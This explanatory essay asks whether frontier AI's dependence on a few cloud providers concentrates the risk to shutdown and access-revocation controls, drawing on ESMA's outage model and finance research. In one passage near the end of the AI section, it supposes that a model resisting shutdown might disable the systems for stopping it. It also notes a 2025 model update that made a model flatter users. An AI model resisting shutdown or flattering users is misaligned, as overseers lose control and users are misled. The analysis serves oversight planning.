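# Frontier AI on a few clouds: does outsourcing remove the single point of failure or move it?

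## How frontier AI depends on a few cloud companies

Frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, run in very large data centres, most of which belong to a few companies. Some developers (companies that train frontier models) own their machines, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, rent nearly all of theirs. They rent mostly from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which rent out computing and storage in their own data centres. Do the means of stopping frontier models also depend on those few companies?

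Plans for dealing with a dangerous model tend to end with someone pausing its training, shutting it down, or cutting off somebody's access to it. A computer has to carry out each of these safety interventions, and that computer may be in the same building as the model, on the same network, and behind the same login system.

### Single points of failure and second sites

A single point of failure is a part that has no substitute and stops the whole system when it fails. In a bakery with one oven, the oven is a single point of failure, because the bakery can't make bread when it breaks. A second oven helps only if the two break for different reasons. If both share a fuse, a blown fuse stops both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several parts meant to back each other up.

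Firms that depend on computers face the same problem with whole buildings, because a fire or flood can disable every machine in a data centre at once, including the spares. Disaster recovery is the practice of preparing a second site that can take over. It dates from the 1970s, when managers of mainframe computers began storing backup tapes elsewhere and arranging to load them on another mainframe. A "hot" second site is already running when the first one fails, a "warm" one is ready to start, and a "cold" one needs substantial work first. Sites that can take over faster cost more to maintain.

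The second site is useless without recent data, so firms continuously copy data to it from the first site, a process called replication. In synchronous replication, a change at the first site is complete only when the second site also has it. Nothing gets lost, but every change has to wait for a round trip between the sites, which limits how far apart they can be. In asynchronous replication, the copy runs a few seconds or minutes behind, so a disaster at the first site destroys any changes that haven't been copied yet. Both methods also copy mistakes. If someone deletes a file at the first site, it soon disappears from the second, so careful firms keep older backups as well.

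A full second site is expensive and sits idle most of the time. From about 2010, cloud providers let firms store their copies for a modest fee and rent machines only for a drill or a real emergency. Providers could afford this because their customers seldom had emergencies on the same day.

Large providers also build separation into their own clouds. A region is a cluster of data centres in one area, and zones are parts of a region built to fail separately. A customer who distrusts that separation can go multi-cloud, running or backing up the same service with more than one provider. The outages of 3 September 2026 are part of the evidence on whether rival clouds fail separately. Renting does change who shares the second site. Thousands of organisations now rely on the same few suppliers and could fail together, a danger known as concentration risk. Some writers on outsourcing argue that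 the single point of failure has merely moved.

### What a frontier model needs

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The chips divide the calculation and keep exchanging results, so the slowest chip or connection limits the speed of each step.

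A training run is hard to spread across many providers as a safeguard, because it needs one large, uniform and well-connected cluster. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, had planned to train its best models across three sites. But the first, Colossus 1 in Memphis, was more than ten miles from the other two, and the connection was slow. It also mixed several generations of chip, so newer chips elsewhere would have had to wait for its older ones. *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (凤凰网科技, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, gives these problems as the reason SpaceX rented the whole site to Anthropic.

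Training produces the model's weights, which are the numbers learned from data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. During training, software periodically saves the current weights to storage as checkpoints, so engineers can stop training and later resume from the last checkpoint.

Serving a model, which means using it to answer users' requests, is much easier to spread across locations than training one. The chips that serve a model must hold its weights in memory. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one working copy needs at least six chips and fits in a standard eight-chip server. A service with hundreds of millions of users runs many such copies, often in several regions, and the copies do not depend on one another as the chips in a training run do.

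Deleting a model's stored file does not stop the model, because the copies already in chip memory keep processing requests until someone stops the software or the machine.

Cloud engineers divide their systems into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane makes changes, such as starting and stopping machines and granting or removing permissions. The data plane carries on the work already set up, such as a running model answering requests. A hotel has a similar division between the front desk, which issues and cancels key cards, and the door locks, which read them. If the front desk's computer crashes, guests who already hold cards can still get into their rooms, but nobody can issue a new card or cancel a stolen one. Cloud engineers build the data plane to keep working while the control plane is down because their customers want websites that stay up.

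A check, such as a filter that screens requests to a model for signs of misuse, can also break. It can then fail open, letting requests through, or fail closed, blocking them. A shop that wants to keep selling would choose to fail open, while a bank would want its vault to fail closed. A model service's choice determines whether a fault stops the model or leaves it running without that check.

### Who hosts whom

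The table shows where five leading developers stood in late 2026. The second column gives medians from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They are in millions of H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed as the developer's chips.

| Developer | Computing power used, end of 2025 | Whose data centres it trains and serves on | Where outsiders buy its models |
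|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; newer contracts with Amazon and Google | OpenAI directly, Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google; SpaceX and CoreWeave added in 2026 | Anthropic directly, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry |
| Google (DeepMind) | 1.58 | Google's own; Google also rents capacity from SpaceX | Google directly, Google Cloud |
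| Meta (Superintelligence Labs) | 1.00 | Meta's own; cloud contracts with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius | Meta has no cloud division; other companies' clouds host its open-weight Llama models |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | SpaceX's own Colossus sites in Memphis | SpaceXAI directly, Microsoft Foundry |

The estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, largely because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its advertising systems. There is little doubt, however, that other companies own virtually all of the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use.

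Both companies have been adding cloud providers. Until recently, OpenAI relied heavily on Microsoft. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that, under a new agreement between them, any product it built with a third party and sold through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) had to run only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) committed to using two gigawatts of capacity built on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Its entire fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The Azure exclusivity ended in April. Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" and normally gets new products first, but OpenAI (2026) may now sell all its products on any cloud.

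Anthropic has spread its computing more widely. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Partners with SpaceX to Expand AI Capacity* lists agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon, five more from Google and the chip designer Broadcom starting in 2027, $30 billion of Azure capacity, and $50 billion of American infrastructure with Fluidstack. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on three families of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs) and says this variety gives customers "greater resilience". That is a fair point about serving the models, but a weaker one about training them, which needs one big cluster. Epoch AI estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier, held the equivalent of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, about two-fifths of the median estimate for Anthropic's total computing power.

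Some companies that rent computing to AI labs also compete with them. Google sells computing to Anthropic while building its own Gemini models. SpaceX agreed to rent a competitor a site it had built for itself. Its deal with Anthropic covers all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By November 2026, SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting AI computing to Anthropic and Google, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

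The last column of the table does not separate models run by their developer from models run by a cloud, a distinction that matters for stopping a model. When someone uses ChatGPT or buys Claude directly from Anthropic, the developer runs the service on rented machines. When a business buys the same model through a cloud's own platform, the cloud runs it. Amazon's platform is Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry, and Google's is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which absorbed Vertex AI in April 2026, according to *Google Cloud launches Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (Mitchell, 2026). These platforms carry the newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra through its own API, Azure and Bedrock. Google's platform added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (Google Cloud, 2026). SpaceXAI's Grok 4.0 reached general release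 on Foundry in February, according to a summary of Microsoft's update by daily.dev, a news site for programmers.

On these platforms, the cloud company owns much of the system that runs the models. Bedrock serves GPT-6 Astra with Amazon's own inference engine, the software that runs the model, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A customer who buys a partner's model from Google Cloud sends each request to Google's address. Epoch AI notes that the developer may lack operational control over this computing and so could not, for example, switch it to research. Epoch AI puts the computing used for cloud-sold Claude at roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing in 2025, and the computing Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI models at up to a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Microsoft has a stronger position than the other clouds because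 the October 2025 agreement left it with rights to OpenAI's model weights and to the code that runs them.

### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta held roughly a tenth. Google held about a quarter, equivalent to some five million H100s, and Chinese companies together held just over 5%, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

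These are shares of chips sold, and many of the newest had yet to be installed. They also don't measure how the chips are used. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 million were operating worldwide at the time, which would put the five developers' share at around 38%. The remaining chips do other work, such as choosing advertisements, generating video and running smaller models.

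That remainder is not spare capacity. Traditional disaster recovery, in which a firm rents a second site only when it needs one, depends on the provider having idle machines. AI chips were scarce in the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting them rose by about 30%. A developer that lost its largest site could move some of its serving elsewhere, but it would struggle to rent another half a million chips at short notice. If those chips were of a different make, its engineers might first have to adapt their software.

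Shares of the general cloud market measure revenue from rented computing of every kind, including payroll databases and online shops. *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196* (Parekh, 2026) ranks Amazon first in this market, Microsoft second and Google third, and AWS took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The ranking by AI chips is different, with Google in the lead. Meta owns a tenth of the chips but has no cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. CoreWeave is one of OpenAI's main hosts but ranks far below the top three general clouds.

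The measure that matters depends on what fails. A power failure at a data center campus full of AI chips cuts AI computing, and the owners' shares of chips roughly indicate how much. A fault in a big cloud's login system affects every customer who signs in through it, including a developer whose chips are elsewhere but whose user accounts or monitoring tools are on that cloud.

### The interventions and the systems behind them

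Five interventions come up repeatedly in discussions of how to stop a harmful model. The last three are forms of access revocation, which means cutting off a user, customer or developer from a model or the computers it runs on.

- To pause training, engineers use the job scheduler, the program that assigns a training run to particular chips. The developer normally operates it, on rented machines. If the scheduler does not respond, the cloud's control plane can stop the machines, and failing that, staff at the data centre can cut the power.
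- To shut down a model, the developer's deployment system withdraws it from the developer's own service and stops the running copies. Copies that a cloud sells need a separate action on that cloud's platform. Amazon even keeps its own retirement timetable: AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 8 September 2027 as the earliest date on which Bedrock will drop the model. A complete and immediate shutdown of GPT-6 Astra would therefore take action on systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. For a model whose weights anyone can download, no such set of systems exists.
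- To revoke a user's access, the developer's account system blocks the login. This is the developer's own software, but it too runs on somebody's servers.
- To revoke a business customer's access, the developer cancels the customer's API keys, the secret codes that a program presents with each request. If the customer bought the model through a cloud, the cloud's identity and permission system does the job instead, and the developer may have to ask for it.
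- To revoke a developer's access, the cloud provider suspends the developer's account, and its control plane then stops the machines or refuses to start new ones. A contract usually governs when the provider may do this. Musk has said that SpaceX can end its agreement with Anthropic early if it gives enough notice, and that it might at some point need the capacity back.

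## The view that outsourcing moves the single point of failure and makes it worse

Many firms rent a second site from a cloud provider and also move their everyday work there. Once they close their own machine rooms, they have no substitute for the provider, so the single point of failure has moved from their building to the provider's.

A firm that outsources may still be better off, since the provider is probably better at running data centres. The risk grows when many firms make the same choice. Twenty firms with their own data centres have twenty single points of failure, each of which can stop one firm. If they all move to the same provider, a fault or a break-in there can stop all twenty at once, even though each firm's decision was sensible.

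People who study finance have made this argument most fully, since they work in a field where a bank failure is manageable unless several banks fail together and cause a crisis.

### Why a shared cloud might be worse for banks

Jon Danielsson and Robert Macrae, who study financial crises, made this case in 2019 in VoxEU's *Systemic consequences of outsourcing to the cloud*. They agree that a specialist provider is cheaper and more secure than a bank's own computer department. But they worry about systemic risk, the risk of a financial crisis severe enough to cause a recession. A typical OECD country can expect such a crisis about every 43 years, and the worst cost trillions of dollars.

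Danielsson and Macrae think a major computer failure on its own could cost hundreds of billions, but that the financial system would normally absorb it. Banks have standby sites, governments can step in with emergency lending, and the authorities rehearse for failures. They worry about a "double coincidence", in which a critical system fails while markets are already panicking. In the autumn of 2008, people wanted so much cash that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank came within a few hours of running out of banknotes. If a critical system had also failed then, the crisis could have been much worse.

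Such coincidences are rare when the two events are unrelated. But outsourcing makes the computer failure bigger and harder to repair if one happens at a bad moment. Danielsson and Macrae give five reasons to expect this.

Banks that run their own computers set them up differently from one another, so a fault that stops one bank usually leaves the others working, even if each system is fragile. Banks that share a cloud lose that protection because one fault in the cloud can stop many of them at once.

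A cloud that serves many banks is also a more attractive target for attackers, just as a burglar would much rather break into a building with a hundred safes than one with a single safe. Putting more clients in one place therefore raises both the damage from a successful attack and the number of people attempting one, although it doesn't make accidents such as fires more likely. Danielsson and Macrae add that even the most security-conscious organisations cannot stop every disgruntled employee or every determined, well-funded adversary.

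The other three reasons concern recovery. A bank that outsources gradually loses the staff who understand both its computers and its business and could improvise in an emergency. The cloud's engineers don't know banking, and because their systems seldom fail, they get little practice handling disasters. In an outage, all the provider's clients will want help at once, and banks will probably have to wait behind defence, government and physical infrastructure. Most providers also work across borders, so a provider's home government may order it to serve domestic customers first.

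Danielsson and Macrae conclude that the cloud "lowers volatility and fattens the tails". Small computer failures become less common, so ordinary years are calmer, but a larger share of the total damage falls in the tail, the rare years when failures are terrible.

The column leaves some doubt about how often the worst failures would occur. Its text describes major failures as becoming "rarer but even more damaging", while its VoxEU abstract refers to an "increased likelihood of catastrophic systemic events". Both can be true if the breakdown of any one computer system becomes rarer while breakdowns big enough to stop many banks at once become more common.

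Danielsson and Macrae want governments to regulate clouds as they regulate power and communications, require spare capacity, and make providers take part in rehearsals. They oppose a state-led European cloud, which they expect would be inefficient and might leave the market even more concentrated. They would encourage banks to use clouds that specialise in finance, because these would understand banks better and serve them first in a crisis. They would also encourage firms that provide similar services to choose different suppliers, but relying on a few specialist clouds would make this harder by leaving similar firms with fewer suppliers to choose from.

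The column is a piece of reasoning and has no figures for how much likelier a joint failure becomes.

### Twenty firms on four clouds

Earlier studies had estimated the cost of a cloud outage, for example at $4 billion to $53 billion for one lasting half a day to three days. *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, 2021) used a simple model to estimate how often many firms would be down at the same time, with and without the cloud. It was written for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities markets regulator.

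Their example is a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers in a financial market and guarantees their trades. Large firms called clearing members deal with it directly and must send it collateral on time. If too many of them go offline together, the clearing house cannot work properly. Asensio and colleagues set the danger point at three members out of twenty, because clearing houses must already be able to withstand the default of their two largest members.

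The model moves forward an hour at a time, and in each hour a firm is either working or down. The incident rate, λ, is the chance that a working firm goes down in the next hour. The repair rate, μ, is the chance that a firm that is down comes back in the next hour. In the long run, breakdowns and repairs have to balance. If a firm is down for a share τ of the time, then (1 − τ)λ = τμ, which rearranges to

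τ = λ / (λ + μ).

The first two rows of the table give the rates that Asensio and colleagues estimated from public outage data. The other rows follow from them.

| | Firm's own data centre | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Incident rate per hour (λ) | 0.18% | 0.056% |
| Repair rate per hour (μ) | 78% | 24% |
| Share of time down (τ) | 0.230% | 0.233% |
| Outages per year | about 16 | about 5 |
| Average length of an outage | 1.3 hours | 4.2 hours |
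| Total downtime per year | 20 hours | 20 hours |

The cloud fails about a third as often but takes about three times as long to repair, so total downtime is about the same. This was a surprise, because Bouveret and Harris had assumed in an early version of the model (*Losses due to cyber risk and concentration risks related to Cloud providers*, 2020) that clouds would have both fewer and shorter outages. Slow repairs would be expected from Danielsson and Macrae's points about recovery, but they are weak evidence for those points, because faults in large clouds may be harder to fix and the two sets of outage data come from different kinds of organisation.

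If two firms are each down for 20 hours a year and fail independently, both are down at once for 0.0023 × 0.0023 of the time, which is less than three minutes a year. If they share a cloud, both are down together for the full 20 hours. Each firm's own downtime is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from sharing.

Twenty firms would lose almost the same combined number of hours to outages whether they ran their own data centres or shared four clouds, but on the clouds they would fail in groups. With their own data centres, they would have about 315 outages a year between them, nearly all of which would stop one firm for about an hour. If each cloud served five firms, there would be only about 20 outages a year, but each would stop five firms for about four hours.

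The danger point is three firms down at once. There are 1,140 ways to choose three firms out of twenty, and if firms fail independently, any particular three are down together 0.0023³ of the time. Allowing for overlaps, the chance that at least three are down in a given hour is about 1.35 in 100,000, or seven minutes a year.

On the four clouds, a single failure stops five firms, which is enough to pass the danger point. The chance that at least one cloud is down is 1 − (1 − 0.00233)⁴, or about 0.93%, which is 81 hours a year. That makes a joint failure about 690 times more likely, although no firm has more downtime than before.

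Clouds could make up for this by being more reliable, but each of the four would have to be down for less than two minutes a year to bring joint failures back down to seven minutes a year. Google Cloud's target for a single region is 99.99% availability, as Asensio and colleagues note. That allows 53 minutes of downtime a year.

Asensio and colleagues themselves estimate that outsourcing makes a joint outage of at least two hours about a thousand times more likely. That is close to the ratio of 690 for joint outages of any length, but a two-hour minimum should make the ratio much larger. A cloud that is down has a 76% chance of staying down for another hour, while three independent firms that are down have only about a 1% chance of all staying down. Requiring the same firms to be down in two consecutive hours raises the ratio to about 48,000, so Asensio and colleagues probably measured duration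 differently. They warn that the model is too simple and the data too poor for accurate estimates. Under the model's assumptions, the figures show a very large increase, but they don't establish how large it is.

### Why slow repairs matter more than frequent failures

Asensio and colleagues also consider systems that can tolerate a short outage, where a joint failure does serious harm only after eight hours, roughly a trading day. At the estimated repair rate, a cloud outage has about a one in seven chance of lasting that long. For an outage at a firm's own data centre, the chance is about one in 40,000, so the chance of three firms being down together for eight hours is practically zero, and only a perfect cloud could match that.

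That comparison reflects the model's assumptions more than the behaviour of real data centres. The model gives a broken system the same chance of recovery in every hour, whatever went wrong, but a data centre can take much longer to recover from a flood than from a minor fault. The clearing houses' reports can't be used to test this assumption, because they give the total downtime in each quarter and leave out the length of each outage.

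Asensio and colleagues therefore tried a less strict target, under which a joint failure of eight hours or more has a chance of about 1 in 10,000 in any given hour. At the estimated rates, the chance that some cloud is down now and will still be down seven hours later is about 14 in 10,000. Halving the number of cloud outages lowers that to 7 in 10,000, which still misses the target. Doubling the repair rate lowers it to about 0.5 in 10,000. Faster repairs help more because an outage becomes long only if it goes unrepaired hour after hour.

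If the harm comes from long outages, slower repairs can do more damage than more frequent outages. This gives some weight to Danielsson and Macrae's concerns about lost expertise and overstretched engineers.

### Adding a second cloud

Suppose each firm also pays for a standby service on one of the other three clouds and can switch to it instantly. A single cloud failure then stops no firm. If two clouds fail together, they stop only the firms that use one as their main provider and the other as backup. Each cloud has five clients, whose backups are spread evenly over the other three, so two failed clouds stop about 3.3 firms on average, just above the danger point of three.

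The chance that at least two of the four clouds are down at once is about 0.003%, or 17 minutes a year. With backups, a joint failure is about 2.4 times more likely than when every firm ran its own data centre, compared with 690 times without them. Asensio and colleagues also find that backups return the risk to around its original level.

The article's parameter table has five clouds and a danger point of four firms, but its text has four clouds and a danger point of three. The text is probably right, because the backup calculation works only with the text's numbers. With five clouds serving four firms each, two failed clouds would stop only two firms. The danger point affects the result much more than the number of clouds does. With five clouds and a danger point of four, outsourcing without backups would make a joint failure about 88,000 times likelier, because four independent firms are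 almost never down at the same moment.

The benefit of a second cloud depends on clouds failing separately. If 10% of each cloud's downtime came from a cause that disabled all four together, a joint failure would be about 19 times more likely than with separate data centres, even if every firm had a backup. Asensio and colleagues accept that shared weaknesses would make backups less effective. But people in the industry told them that clouds tend to have different security strategies, and they add that distance limits how many data centres one natural disaster can hit. The outages of September 2026 are a more direct test of whether clouds fail separately.

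Firms may not buy the backup even when it works. A standby cloud costs money, and much of the benefit goes to everybody else in the market. Bouveret and Harris express a similar problem as a condition under which moving to the cloud raises total costs, leaving aside the provider's fees:

γ(β − α) > τ − qτ_cloud.

The right-hand side is the downtime each firm saves by moving, where q is the chance that a cloud outage reaches its clients. On the left, α is the chance of a joint failure without the cloud, β is the chance with it, and γ is the extra cost of a joint failure for each firm. A firm deciding for itself looks at the right-hand side, its own downtime, but the left-hand side is a cost to the whole market. With the rates estimated in 2021 and every outage reaching every client, the right-hand side is roughly zero, so outsourcing raises total costs if a joint failure does any extra harm.

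Asensio and colleagues conclude that regulators may have to require backups. ESMA published a longer working paper on the model in 2022. *Mitigating the risks of outsourcing IT infrastructure to cloud service providers* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022), a law firm's summary of the working paper, reports that firms were outsourcing to the cloud without backing up.

### How much rests on the assumptions

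The ratio of 690 depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that firms with their own data centres fail independently. Asensio and colleagues admit that this makes outsourcing look worse than it is, since an attacker could hit many firms directly without going through a cloud. Firms with separate data centres also buy the same software, and a bad update can stop all of them at once. If 1% of their downtime came from causes that hit all twenty firms together, the ratio would fall from 690 to about 260, and at 10% it would fall to about 40.

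The other assumption is that a cloud outage stops all of the cloud's clients. Real outages are often limited to one region or one service. Suppose each client of a failed cloud had only a one in five chance of losing service. The chance that at least three of the five clients lost service would then be about 6%, and the ratio would again be about 40.

If 10% of in-house downtime were shared and each cloud outage affected a fifth of clients, a joint failure would be only about twice as likely in the cloud as with separate data centres. Each firm's own downtime would fall from 20 hours a year to about four. Many regulators would accept that trade-off. The percentages are illustrative, but they show that the case for a huge increase in risk depends on the model's assumptions about common causes and partial outages.

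The data behind the two rates are thin as well. The cloud rates come from outages that one provider, Google Cloud, reported between 2016 and 2020, averaged over 16 types of service, so they don't measure outages of the whole cloud. Asensio and colleagues also left out observations with no outages, which makes failures look more frequent than they were. Clearing members publish no comparable data, so records from ten clearing houses are used instead.

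Some of the model's omissions make the cloud look too safe. The model treats failures as random, so it can't represent an attacker who chooses a cloud because so many firms depend on it. Asensio and colleagues cite research by Aldasoro and others that found lower losses from cyber incidents where investment in cloud services was higher. But that research covered only small losses, which Danielsson and Macrae also expect the cloud to reduce, and it has little bearing on rare, very large attacks.

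The arguments about lost variety and shared outages therefore have a clear logic, and the model shows how strong these effects could be. The claim that outsourcing creates a richer target for attackers is plausible but unquantified.

### From banks to AI

Financial firms' reliance on shared clouds led Britain to create a regime for supervising outside suppliers that many of them depend on. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes reliance on a few AI developers as the counterpart of that cloud problem. A few firms supply the models, and the infrastructure underneath them is "more concentrated still". No single bank can see how many others depend on the same supplier, so a bank that checks only its own arrangements will miss the danger.

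A similar warning appears in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review that Yoshua Bengio and other independent experts prepare for governments. Its section on market concentration and single points of failure is mostly about models. If hospitals, banks and other critical services all use the same few models, a problem with one model could affect all of them. According to the review, there was "little research" on predicting or mitigating such failures.

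The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) no longer gives the subject its own section. It still warns that widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure, and that models built separately may share weaknesses.

A shared model and a shared cloud are different problems with different remedies. If a model has a flaw, every copy has it, whichever cloud it runs on. Running the model on three clouds instead of one protects users against a power failure but not against the flaw. Users would need a different model to avoid the flaw, and even that might not be enough if separately built models share weaknesses.

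*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is about insuring AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. It distinguishes many small, unrelated claims, which an insurer can cope with, from claims by thousands of customers on the same day, which may bankrupt it.

Trout and colleagues list dependence on a few clouds as one source of such claims. AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing, storage and networking that AI agents use, so a regional outage, a configuration mistake or a successful attack at any of them could disable a large fraction of agents. They list dependence on model providers separately. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 80% of that market. A provider can cause trouble without any breakdown, for example by retiring a popular model or making a change that turns out badly.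 In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions.

With three clouds and three model providers, the AI industry as a whole faces concentration risk rather than a single point of failure in the strict sense, because if one company failed, the others would still be working. Each is still a single point of failure for customers who have no alternative.

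Trout and colleagues give two reasons why a model provider's failure might do less damage than its market share suggests. Each provider offers several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications on these models keep a hot backup with another provider. If most do keep one, they are better prepared than the financial firms that outsourced to the cloud without a backup.

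These backups may be less independent than they look. A company might use Claude and keep GPT-6 Astra as its backup, but buy both through Amazon Bedrock. That would protect it from a problem at either developer, but not from one at Bedrock. Even if the company bought directly from each developer, both models might run on the same cloud, since Anthropic and OpenAI now rent from several of the same companies. Backups might also lack capacity, because AI chips have been scarce and a large provider's customers would all switch to the others at once if it went down.

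The major clouds may be more reliable than the companies that provide the models. Trout and colleagues credit these clouds with a proven record of high resilience and little downtime, but don't think model providers have one yet. For people who use AI at work, the developer's own software may cause interruptions more often than the cloud it runs on.

Insurers currently limit their losses by excluding large outages at model providers and capping payouts at tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues call these measures "blunt (but effective)" and want better models of the risk, but the data for such models barely exist. Nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depends on the same two or three clouds, so a version of ESMA's calculation for AI would have to start with guesses.

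The comparison with banks also has limits for training. Banks can run payroll on their own premises, so moving to a cloud replaces many separate sites with a few shared ones. Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster, whoever owns it. If Anthropic bought the Indiana campus it rents from Amazon, a fire there would be just as damaging. Outsourcing increases the risk mainly when several developers share a provider, or when they share its login and control systems.

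All these writers also treat an outage as the harm, because customers lose a service they need. But for someone trying to stop a dangerous model, the harm comes if the model keeps running while the system for stopping it is down. That requires two things to go wrong at once, the kind of double coincidence that worries Danielsson and Macrae.

If outages were unrelated to the need for the control system, a system that was down as often as the clouds in ESMA's model would be unavailable about one time in 430 when somebody needed it. But an outage and the need for the system could easily have the same cause. An attacker misusing a model would have good reason to disable the system that could cut off access, and a model resisting shutdown might do the same. The average rate of cloud outages would then be a poor measure of the danger. If several developers relied on the same cloud for these controls,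 one successful attack could disable the controls for all of them.

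## The view that large clouds, with backups and supervision, leave their users safer

ESMA's model compared clouds with clearing houses, which have strong reasons to keep their computers running and the money to do it. Most firms aren't like that. A small insurer may have one machine room, no second site, and a few technicians, with nobody on duty at night. Defenders of large clouds argue that such a firm becomes much safer when it moves to one, and that backups and supervision can deal with the remaining risk that many firms will fail together.

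### What a large provider can afford

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, argued in *Third-party dependencies in cloud services* (2019) that a large provider spreads its security spending over many customers. It can therefore pay for data centres in several places and for specialists who keep up with new kinds of attack, which few banks could match alone. Some providers also design their own hardware, such as Google's security chip. Custom parts can avoid weaknesses found in off-the-shelf ones.

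Running machines in separate zones also helps. In July 2026, a cooling failure in one zone of a European region interrupted three Google services for 14 hours and 55 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). A customer with machines in a second zone could switch to them, while a firm whose only machine room overheats has to wait for the repair.

The claim that clouds also repair faults faster is less certain. The Financial Stability Board notes that technological failures at clouds rarely last long, and that several providers have recovered with little or no effect on customers. But in the data behind ESMA's model, cloud outages lasted longer than those at clearing houses. A cloud with engineers on duty all night probably repairs faults faster than a small insurer, but these figures don't show that it does so faster than a well-run data centre.

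Moving to a cloud does not by itself make a firm secure, either. The provider looks after the buildings and machines, but the customer still decides who may read which files. The Financial Stability Board cites a survey in which more than eight in ten IT and security professionals said mistakes in setting up their cloud systems had led to security or compliance incidents.

The board concluded in December 2019 that financial firms' use of clouds posed no immediate risk to financial stability. Few of them ran critical systems on a cloud then, and about 70% of financial companies in one survey were still at an initial or trial stage. Another survey, of 294 firms, found that they used at least two providers on average and that the same four were popular in every region, but it did not measure how heavily the firms depended on them. The board had not analysed what banks or clouds were doing to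 limit the risk. From the start of 2020, financial firms sped up their plans to rely on clouds, according to a British report covered by Computer Weekly. The 2019 conclusion is therefore weak evidence about the risk today.

### Whether cloud users lose less when something goes wrong

There is some evidence that clouds reduce the cost of ordinary incidents. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *The drivers of cyber risk*, analysed 3,228 cyber incidents with known costs, including accidents as well as attacks. They compared incidents at firms of similar size and the same type, and measured cloud use by how much cloud computing each firm's industry bought. Each extra percentage point of cloud use was associated with a cost about 1.5% lower.

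The median loss was about $100,000, although the largest was $4 billion. Aldasoro and colleagues warn against extending the result to disasters. They think a cloud can absorb small shocks, but that once an attack gets past its defences, the connections that normally make it resilient can spread the damage. They expect growing dependence on clouds to make very large losses more likely.

The evidence looks weaker in the journal version by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2022), which covers 3,705 American incidents. Cloud use on its own has no statistically significant link with costs. A link appears only after adjusting for how much of an industry's data is digital, and each additional percentage point of cloud use is then associated with about 4% lower costs. The benefit shrinks towards zero among the costliest incidents but never becomes a harm.

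The two versions also report opposite results for incidents that hit several firms at once, which matter most for concentration risk. In the 2020 version, heavier cloud use was associated with lower costs in such incidents, but a footnote in the 2022 version reports an association with higher costs.

Both versions measure cloud use by industry, so they can't compare a cloud user with a similar firm that runs its own machines. Industries that use clouds heavily may have better technical staff, and the 2020 version found that skills reduce costs too. Aldasoro and colleagues don't claim that the cloud caused the savings. They studied the cost of incidents that had happened, so their results don't show whether cloud users have fewer incidents.

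### Why one backup survived and another burned

According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google staff left one field blank in early 2023 when they used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. The software defaulted to a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning because the software sent warnings only for deletions that customers had requested.

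UniSuper had prepared for an outage by duplicating its systems, but the duplicate was part of the same private cloud, so the deletion removed both. A joint statement on UniSuper's website places the two copies in two "geographies", while Google Cloud's later review places them in two zones of a single region.

The accounts also differ on which backups saved the data. In the joint statement, the two companies credit backups that UniSuper held with another provider, which limited the loss of data and made it much easier to restore the systems. In its review, Google Cloud credits backups in its separate storage service and another company's backup software. Both accounts can be true, because deleting the private cloud did not delete either set of backups.

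OVHcloud, a French provider, lost a data centre to a fire in 2021. Some customers also lost their backups because these were kept in the same building, as Lopez and Nkameni note in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026).

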